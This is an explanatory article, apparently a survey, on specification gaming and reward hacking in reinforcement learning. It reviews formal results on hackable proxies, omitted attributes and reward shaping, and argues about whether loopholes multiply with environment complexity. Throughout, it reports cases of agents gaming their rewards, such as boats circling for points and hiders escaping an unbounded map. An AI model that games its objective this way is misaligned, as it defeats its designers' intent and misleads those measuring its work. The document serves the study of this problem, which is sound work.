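# Specification gaming in open-world reinforcement learning: why unforeseen loopholes multiply as environments grow more complex

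## What specification gaming is, and what makes an environment open

Specification gaming is behaviour in which an artificial agent satisfies the wording of its task but not the purpose. Researchers see it most often in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and so can earn its reward either by cleaning the office or by shutting its eyes. They expected such shortcuts to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and later writers on AI safety have repeated the prediction in several forms.

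In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation (the state), chooses something to do (the action) and receives a number (the reward), after which the situation changes. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its policy. One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes so that the total reward rises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

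The designer's wishes affect that cycle only through the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length text, points out that the policy optimises the reward as implemented, and advises engineers to log the real measures of a task separately from the training reward.

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that stands in for it during training. Designers often have to use a proxy. Winning at NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is easy to detect, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would get no usable signal, so researchers commonly train on the game's score. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020), which turned the game into a training environment for agents, recommends the score as a sensible measure of progress but acknowledges that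 expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. Other objectives are hard to express as a formula, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation. Some can be only partly observed, such as the state of an office that a robot sees only through its camera.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Later work often cites this definition. Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for the same thing, but a few writers distinguish the two terms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for what it does in use, while granting that training may often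 cause the behaviour seen in use.

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so the term covers a simulated world's rules, limits and code as well as the reward formula. A loophole is any course of action that the environment permits and that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true objective.

Whether a surprising behaviour counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place that move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and undesirable tricks at the other, but concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. A researcher who uses an Atari game only to compare learning algorithms may not mind if the agent wins through a loophole,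 but someone who wants a robot to stack blocks will. The number of loopholes therefore depends on the designer's intentions and can't be determined from the environment alone.

### Reward flaws and environment flaws

Loopholes come from flaws in either the reward or the environment. A reward flaw means the agent can earn reward for the wrong thing while staying within the intended mechanics. In a much-cited example, a boat-racing agent circled for points and never finished the race. An environment flaw allows something the designer assumed impossible, such as a trick with faulty simulated physics, even though the reward may describe the goal well enough. Dharna and colleagues sort their accounts this way and observe that designers usually address reward flaws by revising what the agent earns reward for, and environment flaws by fixing bugs or enforcing limits they had left unstated.

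Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between environment flaws and reward flaws "necessarily fuzzy", and two of their cases show why. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area at first had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it indefinitely. The researchers changed both the environment, by walling in the area, and the reward, by adding a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues class the case as an environment flaw but say it could easily have been classed as a reward flaw. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the zone where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the fighting. The researchers altered the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving the zone, the same behaviour would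 have counted as a reward flaw.

The reward function and the environment together determine which behaviours earn reward, so a designer who wants to stop a behaviour can often either make it impossible or stop it earning reward. The label records which repair the researchers chose. It also follows that nobody can judge a reward function without knowing the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that rewarding an agent for picking up items along a path is a reasonable way to get it to follow the path, unless the items reappear after collection, in which case the agent does best by standing still and collecting them repeatedly. The reward function is the same in both cases, and one added mechanism creates the loophole. This is the simplest reason to suspect that the size and richness of an environment matter.

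### The claim of 2016

Amodei and colleagues wrote that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem, and that they believed it was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They had no measurements of its frequency at different levels of complexity. They drew on scattered instances from unrelated fields, which they took as a sign of general causes, and on a list of six ways the problem can arise.

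Not all six depend on complexity. Goodhart's law, for example, says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain, and can do so as easily in a one-room flat as in a tower block. Complexity matters more directly in the comparison with software bugs, although Amodei and colleagues apply that comparison more to the agent and its available strategies than to the surrounding world. It also matters in what they call environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute every reward, even the score of a board game, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with that device.

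"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that gaming might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct it during development. It might become more severe with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer timescales. The paper also suggests that the simplicity of existing systems may explain why so few people had studied such problems. These remarks can be read as a prediction that gaming will be rare or harmless in small tasks and more troublesome in large ones.

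The original sentence pairs agents with environments, and later versions do the same. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that correct specification will become harder as policies produce more complex outputs or become more capable of exploiting mistakes. The complexity of the environment and the capability of the agent are quite different causes, because either can increase without the other.

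### What complexity consists of

"Complexity" covers at least five properties of an environment, and one can increase without the others. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on paper ranks near the bottom on all of them. NetHack and the block-building survival game Minecraft rank near the top on most. The NetHack entries below are based on Küttler and colleagues, and the Minecraft entry is based on *MineDojo* (2022), a framework for training agents in that game.

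| Part of complexity | Noughts and crosses | NetHack or Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 5,478 legal positions; never more than nine moves to choose from | NetHack: 93 actions, over 450 items and 580 monster types, over 50 levels that the program generates afresh |
| Episode length | Nine moves at most | NetHack: tens of thousands of turns when an expert wins, and easily hundreds of thousands in an average winning game |
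| Interacting mechanisms | One: a mark fills a square for good | NetHack: water, rust, grease, curses and monsters all affect one another |
| Possible goals | One: three in a row | Minecraft: no set goal; thousands of tasks in MineDojo alone |
| Permeability of the boundary | Nothing outside the nine squares affects the result | NetHack: the test rules must forbid reloading saved games and manipulating the random number generator |

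The gap in the number of states is larger than the table suggests. A crude count for noughts and crosses, with three possible contents for each of nine squares, gives 19,683 arrangements, many of them illegal. The same count for a single NetHack screen, with 5,991 possible symbols in each of 21 by 79 cells, gives a number more than 6,000 digits long. Most of those screens could never occur, but the count also leaves out the hero's belongings and every level of the dungeon except the current one.

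Interactions between mechanisms are harder to convey with numbers. Küttler and colleagues describe how a hero can get past Medusa, who lives on an island surrounded by water that rusts metal armour and erases scrolls. A can of grease prevents the rust, and a greased bag keeps its contents dry. Greased armour also stops a kraken from seizing and drowning the hero. But if the can is cursed, the grease gets on the hero's hands, and the hero's weapon and rings slip off. A towel removes the grease and, worn over the eyes, protects against Medusa's deadly gaze. The hero can also freeze the water by magic and walk across. Each object can be described briefly, but someone writing a reward for reaching the far side would have to consider how the objects affect one another.

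Having many possible goals also means writing more specifications. Minecraft defines no reward or storyline, so anyone training an agent there has to write a new specification for each task. NetHack has an official way to win, but the version released to researchers also came with seven smaller tasks, including collecting gold, finding food and reaching a character called the Oracle. Each task has its own reward, and any of these rewards could contain a mistake.

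A task is closed when its states, actions and rules are few enough, and separate enough from their surroundings, for a designer to check them. An environment is open when it has many interacting mechanisms, long episodes and many possible goals, or when it can be affected by things outside it that the designer did not model. This last condition can be enough by itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses that a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held in 1997 on an endless board. One entry was a neural network developed through simulated evolution, a trial-and-error method related to reinforcement learning. It won many games by opening with a move to a very distant square. The rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed,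 which forfeited the match. The endless board did increase the number of states, but a rival that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed. The loophole was in the computers' memory, which the rules of noughts and crosses do not cover.

An environment can evidently have a vast number of states without having loopholes, if its specification is simple and correct. In Go, for example, a full-sized board allows roughly 10^170 positions, far too many for anyone to inspect, but the game has few rules, one goal and no interaction with the outside world. AlphaGo famously surprised people with a good move rather than by exploiting a loophole.

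Researchers can also vary the parts of complexity separately. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) introduces a toolkit for building custom tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules, made because the full game is poorly suited to studying one question in isolation. An experimenter could use it to keep the interacting mechanisms but reduce the dungeon to a single room. Comparing noughts and crosses with the full game of NetHack changes all five parts at once, so the experimenter could not tell which part caused any difference in specification gaming.

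### Three claims about growth

"More common" is as ambiguous as "complexity". Someone who says that loopholes multiply in larger worlds may mean that more loopholes exist there (the existence claim), that designers foresee a smaller share of them (the foresight claim), or that agents find more of them (the discovery claim).

The cleaning robot example illustrates the difference between the loopholes that exist, those the designer has foreseen, and those the agent has used. Suppose the robot earns reward when its camera sees no litter, and the office has four places where it could hide litter instead of binning it. The designer has thought of two of the four, and the robot has so far used one.

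If the office gains an identical second floor, it has eight hiding places, and the designer, reasoning as before, lists four of them. There are now more hiding places, but the robot still uses only one because its training ends before it ever takes the lift.

In the original office, we could replace a cupboard that is on the designer's list, but that the robot never used, with a floor hatch the designer doesn't know about. The office would still have four hiding places and the robot would still use one of them, but the designer would now foresee a quarter of the hiding places instead of half.

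Finally, if the original office and the list stay the same but the robot trains ten times as long, it comes to use three hiding places. The only difference is which hiding places the robot has found.

The number of loopholes can even rise while observed gaming falls. A larger world may contain more loopholes but also make each one harder to find, so an agent with fixed search power (the share of possible behaviours that it can explore and exploit) might game its reward less often than before.

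Krakovna and colleagues make two of the three claims in one article. The foresight claim is that as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail, researchers become more likely to build in false assumptions. They present this as a plausible expectation and give no data. The discovery claim is that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification that a poorer algorithm would miss. This can happen even if the environment stays the same. For example, Dharna and colleagues report that in NetHack, an agent helped by a language model found a loophole in the Oracle task that had always been there but that earlier algorithms had not uncovered.

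Of the three, discovery is the easiest to study by experiment, because a researcher can build a faulty specification and then vary the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with faulty rewards and found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Their experiments don't fully separate the agent from the environment, because two of the capabilities they varied, how finely the agent could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were, could also be considered properties of the environment.

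Some experimenters plant the loophole themselves. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap between proxy and true reward into a small closed task, so the effect of a remedy on that gap can be measured exactly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a method for adding known bugs to existing environments. It assumes the originals have no bugs, and acknowledges that the method does not suit complex environments that do. Planting loopholes lets experimenters measure precisely which ones agents find, but not how many a large world would contain on its own, because the experimenters chose the number in advance.

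Other kinds of evidence bear on other claims. A proof can establish whether loopholes must exist for a given class of specifications, but not whether they multiply as environments grow. Counting arguments concern how the existence of loopholes and designers' ability to foresee them change with the size of the environment. A case report shows that one loophole existed and that one agent found it, usually to the designer's surprise, but it can't show how many loopholes there were in total, because nobody can report those that no agent has found. Experiments that hold the agent fixed and enlarge the environment would come closest to testing the 2016 claim. Records from the training of language models mix evidence on all three claims, since developers change the agents and the environments together. Repair studies bear mainly on foresight, because each loophole that turns up after a repair is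 one the designers still hadn't foreseen.

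## Proofs about when a specification can be gamed

A proxy reward would be safe to optimise if improving it could never worsen the outcome by the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined this condition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and worked out which pairs of rewards satisfy it. They found that almost no pairs do when the agent may follow any policy.

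### Hackable and unhackable rewards

The definition uses the value of a policy π, written J(π), which is the total reward the policy earns on average. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma). At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight per step, and at γ = 1 delay makes no difference.

Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

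J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, π scores higher than π′ on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. Such a pair makes the rewards hackable even if the difference is small or the agent never finds either policy. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy value never lowers the true value.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, as when one is double the other. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, so it can't contradict the true reward but also gives the agent nothing to learn from. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be simpler than the true reward, still useful, and unhackable.

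Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy rewards. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, which is worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2. A proxy that gives every room the same reward when their values differ can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on those values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable, but if the last room is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the third.

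All these conclusions are for a robot that follows a fixed plan, and they can change if the robot can choose at random. Suppose a simpler robot cleans exactly one room a day, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the kitchen and 0 for cleaning any other room.

| Policy | True value per day | Proxy value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen | 3 | 1 |
| Always clean the bedroom | 2 | 0 |
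| Always clean the attic | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen with probability ¼, otherwise the attic | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Among the three fixed plans, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it gives the bedroom and the attic the same score. Adding the random policy makes the pair hackable, because that policy scores higher than always cleaning the bedroom on the proxy (0.25 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1.5 against 2).

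Skalse and colleagues prove the general case. Over all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and each count weighted by the corresponding reward. Each policy is a point in a space of these counts, and each reward function defines a direction in that space along which value rises. If the two directions differ, some step raises one value and lowers the other. When the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy (that is, contains an open set), a small enough step of this kind from that policy leads to another policy in the set. This pair of policies makes the rewards hackable.

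The theorem still applies if the agent uses only policies within some fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic, because both sets contain small neighbourhoods of this kind.

The result is reversed for a finite set of policies, which has gaps between its members. A non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy then always exists. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Policy values change continuously along the path, so two policies must tie before they swap places. Stopping at the first new tie gives a proxy that values some policies equally where the true reward ranked them differently, but reverses no rankings, like the earlier proxy that gave the same reward for the bedroom and the attic.

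*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Two policies always do, so the theorem needs at least three. For example, if a robot can clean only the kitchen or only the bedroom, no simpler proxy exists, because any proxy must rank the two policies correctly, rank them wrongly or treat them as equal.

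Having infinitely many policies doesn't guarantee that a pair is hackable, either. If the robot could either always clean the kitchen or choose between the bedroom and the attic with any probabilities, the proxy in the table would still be unhackable, because every mixture of the two rooms would earn nothing on the proxy and be worth at most 2.

The theorem about stochastic policies covers any finite environment where the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state, including an example from Skalse and colleagues with just two states and two actions. If nearly every imperfect proxy is already hackable in an environment that small, hackability can't become much more common in a larger one. The theorem shows that gaming is possible almost everywhere, but it gives no reason to think that gaming grows with complexity.

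The finite case is slightly more informative. In a house with any number of equally valuable rooms and a robot that follows fixed plans, a proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, but a proxy that leaves out two rooms and rewards the rest equally is hackable. Whether the proxy can be hacked therefore depends on how many rooms it leaves out, regardless of the size of the house. Getting from this result to the 2016 claim would require showing that designers leave out more as the world gets bigger.

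### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts disagreements in both directions, including policies that score badly on the proxy reward but very well on the true reward. For example, the mere possibility of a dish-washing robot solving climate change could make a reward for washing dishes hackable, though a robot is unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. Their results also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

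They stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. By their count, the faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues built led to gaming in five of nine settings. As improvements, they suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting each one by the chance that training encounters it.

Later work has relaxed the definition in more limited ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also calls the definition "particularly strict", proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one according to the proxy and a reference policy. If training reaches the proxy's optimum and that optimum beats the reference policy on the proxy, it can't be worse than the reference policy on the true reward. But the guarantee doesn't cover the policies the agent passes through on the way, and real training may well stop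 at one of those.

### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so a trivial reversal counts as much as a disaster. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider how bad the outcome can get. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and a person's true utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps pushing it towards the highest feasible level.

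They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes revenue and engagement but omits diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure.

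Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. True utility is then 16 and the proxy is 2. As the agent shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20 and the proxy to 10, at which point all four attributes are at 5. The proxy can still rise to about 14.1, but only if diversity and well-being fall to zero, which lowers true utility to about 14.1, less than at the start. A designer who checked the system halfway would have seen both true utility and the proxy rising.

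Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the specification ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which continued optimisation pushes true utility below any chosen level u, whatever algorithm the agent uses. The first is that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

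The proof starts with all the feasible states whose utility is at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits frees resources to increase one it includes. This raises the proxy score above the highest in the set, so the new state must lie outside the set, with utility below u. An agent that keeps pushing the proxy toward its maximum eventually exceeds that score too, so its utility also falls below u.

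Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and show that the condition is met if each sensitivity declines towards zero as its attribute grows, given some restrictions on the form of U and C. Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. If U = 2A + B and A + B can't exceed 10, an agent whose proxy counts only A will keep increasing U as it gives up B to raise A, however low B falls.

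The theorem applies whether the proxy omits one attribute out of two or a thousand out of a million, and it doesn't show that the damage increases with the number of attributes. But it suggests why interactions between mechanisms might matter, because the damage depends on attributes competing for the same resources. An agent can improve one part of an environment without taking anything from the others if the parts are separate, but when they are closely connected, the improvement is more likely to take resources from something the designer forgot. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, but its meta-review records reviewers' reservations about how far the model applies to real systems and a complaint that the conditions were hard to interpret (NeurIPS, 2020).

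One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the agent leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it found it. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in utility. They admit that it is difficult to make an agent protect many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for a person to keep revising the proxy. This doesn't work against the worst possible agent, which might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore requires an efficient agent, one that sacrifices an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The person gives it a proxy of the most sensitive attributes and revises the list as sensitivities change. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, against about 0.07 for the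 other two, so they belong in the first proxy. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and it is time to stop. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the revisions.

Combining the remedies guarantees that the process converges on the best feasible state if the assumptions of both hold. As the list of things people value grows, it becomes harder to protect all the omitted ones or to track which matter most.

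### Potential-based shaping

Some loopholes come from rewards that designers add to help the agent learn. When success is rare, as in NetHack, designers often reward signs of progress as well, which is known as reward shaping. In 1998, researchers teaching an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. The circling boat exploited a similar loop.

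Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't produce this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, it receives the following on top of its ordinary reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential. If the bicycle circles through three places with potentials of 0, 4 and 7, it gains 4, then 3, then loses 7 on the way back to the start. On any loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero. A bonus that rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalize moving away would give the bicycle 7 on every lap.

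When γ is less than 1, all the potentials except the first cancel in the discounted total, so the bonuses over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every policy's value shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. When γ = 1, episodes have to end for the total to be well defined, and all terminal states need the same potential, usually zero.

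Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known errors in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

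Even a small bonus outside this set can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent with a valuable final goal and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives a twentieth of the final reward for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there and never reaching the final goal.

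In Skalse and colleagues' terms, potential-based shaping produces a reward equivalent to the original, so it preserves any flaws in the original. If a boat race rewards points instead of finishing, shaping may help the boat learn faster, but circling will still be the best policy. Shaping also doesn't protect against flaws in the environment. If a bug lets a robot walk through a wall, the robot still receives the ordinary reward on arrival, and the shaping bonuses cancel just as they would on the intended route.

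The guarantee holds in environments of any size, but it only removes loopholes caused by shaping the reward badly. Long tasks with rare rewards give designers more reason to shape the reward, and so more chances to make this mistake. Finding out how often they make it requires empirical evidence.

### Longer tasks and less predictable worlds

Two papers from 2026 come nearer to proving that complexity matters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent that has the correct reward but trains in a simulation where actions have different consequences than in the real environment. The two sets of rules governing these consequences are exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulation but worse in reality. Over all policies, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of rules is exploitable. In this setting, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does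 not guarantee that the problem can be avoided.

The paper goes on to ignore small reversals. A reversal counts only if the gap between the two policies exceeds a tolerance ε in both worlds. Let δ measure the simulation's worst error, as the largest share of probability that it misplaces after any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, no reversal can count as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, is no greater than

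H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A simulation that misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability is safe over a horizon of 11 steps. To be safe over 101 steps, it has to be a hundred times more accurate. Task length is one part of complexity, and it therefore affects how much a given flaw can matter. But the bound describes the worst case, so a longer task might contain no serious reversal, or one that no agent finds.

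For the other result, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must carry to be safe when a very capable agent optimizes it. The designer writes the proxy without knowing the exact environment. The agent then learns the environment and chooses whichever policy scores best on the proxy.

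Their calculation uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments that the agent might face. If p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information, where D depends on the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the acceptable level is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal corresponds to 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a thousand, the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits, and with p at one in a million it needs 2.3 million.

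The multiplier 1/p arises because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify enough of them for the agent to be able to reach at least one. In a closed task where the designer knows that some outcome is always attainable, p equals 1 and the multiplier has no effect. If nobody can predict which outcomes will be attainable, p may be tiny and the multiplier large. This is close to the idea that specifications become harder to write as environments become more open.

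However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences are rarely like this, since someone who knows that a tidy office is good can guess that a slightly tidier one is good too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the multiplier would still be large. Their argument considers the case where the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a group as broad as "the office is tidy" would almost always contain something attainable, which would bring the multiplier close to 1.

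In their model, the danger also depends on the agent's ability. Random or simple behaviour is safe under their conditions. They also prove that, however tightly the proxy's information is limited, there is some proxy within the limit that gives better results than an uninformed policy when the agent optimises it weakly enough. A less predictable world can therefore require a longer specification for safety without making a weak agent more dangerous.

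## Counting arguments: why omissions multiply in a larger world

The theorems on hackable rewards apply to a world with two states as readily as to one with millions, so anyone arguing that gaming grows with complexity has to count something that larger worlds have more of. Amodei and colleagues suggested one such count by comparing loopholes to software bugs. They argued that workable hacks become more likely as the agent and its available strategies become more complex, just as bugs become much more likely as a program becomes more complex. In their example, an agent playing the video game Super Mario could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game.

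### Loopholes as bugs

A short calculation makes the comparison exact. Suppose an environment contains n mechanisms, such as water, rust and grease in NetHack, and any two of them might combine in a way the designer didn't intend. The number of pairs is m = n(n − 1)/2. If each pair has an independent probability p of creating a loophole, the chance that no pair creates one is (1 − p)^m, and the chance of at least one loophole is

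1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each pair of mechanisms independently has a probability p = 0.001 of creating a loophole, ten mechanisms form 45 pairs and have about a 4 per cent chance of creating at least one. A hundred mechanisms form 4,950 pairs, and the chance is about 99 per cent. The expected number of loopholes rises 110-fold, from 0.045 to 4.95, when the number of mechanisms rises tenfold. The number of three-way combinations grows even faster, from 120 to 161,700.

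The value of p is invented for illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because software flaws often share a cause. Suppose one collision routine handles every pair of objects, so that either all the pairs create loopholes or none do. The chance of at least one loophole is then 0.1 per cent in both environments. The larger one still averages 4.95 loopholes, but only because it very occasionally has thousands.

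The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as the environment grows. Better testing might lower p, but to keep the chance of a loophole at 4 per cent with a hundred freely interacting mechanisms, it would have to reduce p to about one in 110,000. Designers can also limit the number of pairs by keeping mechanisms apart. If the hundred mechanisms belong to ten groups of ten and interact only within their group, they form 450 pairs, and the chance of a loophole is 36 per cent. The bug comparison is therefore a good reason to expect more loopholes in a world like NetHack, where almost anything can affect anything else, but a weaker one for a large world made of separate compartments.

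### More qualities than checks

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an employer can measure only part of what a worker does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, so that paying more for one draws attention away from the others. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested. In the model, such neglect can occur, and a fixed wage is sometimes better than any bonus. The case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities competing with it become harder to measure.

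Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, put an AI agent in the worker's place. They acknowledge that their first result is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and add an argument about growth. They start from five axioms, which they intend to be hard for any alignment researcher to deny:

1. The agent's work has at least two separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Their number is N.
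2. The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.
5. An agent with T tools that it can combine has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to get right, where α is a constant greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

The fifth axiom also counts pairs. Each tool adds one quality, whether the agent uses it correctly. Each interacting pair adds another, such as whether the agent properly passes one tool's output to the other. The constant α is the share of pairs that interact.

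In the model, the agent's effort depends partly on the reward and partly on the designer's true objective, which the agent has absorbed to some extent. The reward's share of the influence is λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. The agent gives an evaluated quality i, with true worth wᵢ and reward weight rᵢ, a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and gives an omitted quality only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Proposition 1 is that the agent puts no more effort into the omitted qualities than the designer would want, and usually less, so the result is worse than the best possible.

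For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation rewards one at its true worth, and λ is 0.5. The agent gives the evaluated quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If the level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the evaluated quality, whereas the designer would prefer an even split. The agent's split produces about 5 per cent less total value than an even split would.

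Proposition 2 deals with growth. Let C(T) be the budget for evaluating an agent with T tools, and suppose each check costs at least c, so that K is at most C(T)/c. Since N is at least αT(T − 1)/2, coverage (the ratio K/N) can't exceed

2C(T) / (αcT(T − 1)).

If the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, this limit falls towards zero. Wang and Huang consider such a budget the normal case, because each new tool takes about as much effort to connect as the last, but more effort to test with every existing tool.

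Suppose α is 0.2, the number of qualities is the minimum the axiom allows, and the designer can afford two checks per tool.

| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 20 | Full |
| 50 | 295 | 100 | 34% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 2,000 | 2% |

The designer is as careful as before and still makes two checks per tool. But with 100 tools, full coverage would take almost eleven checks per tool.

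### Weak points in the theorem

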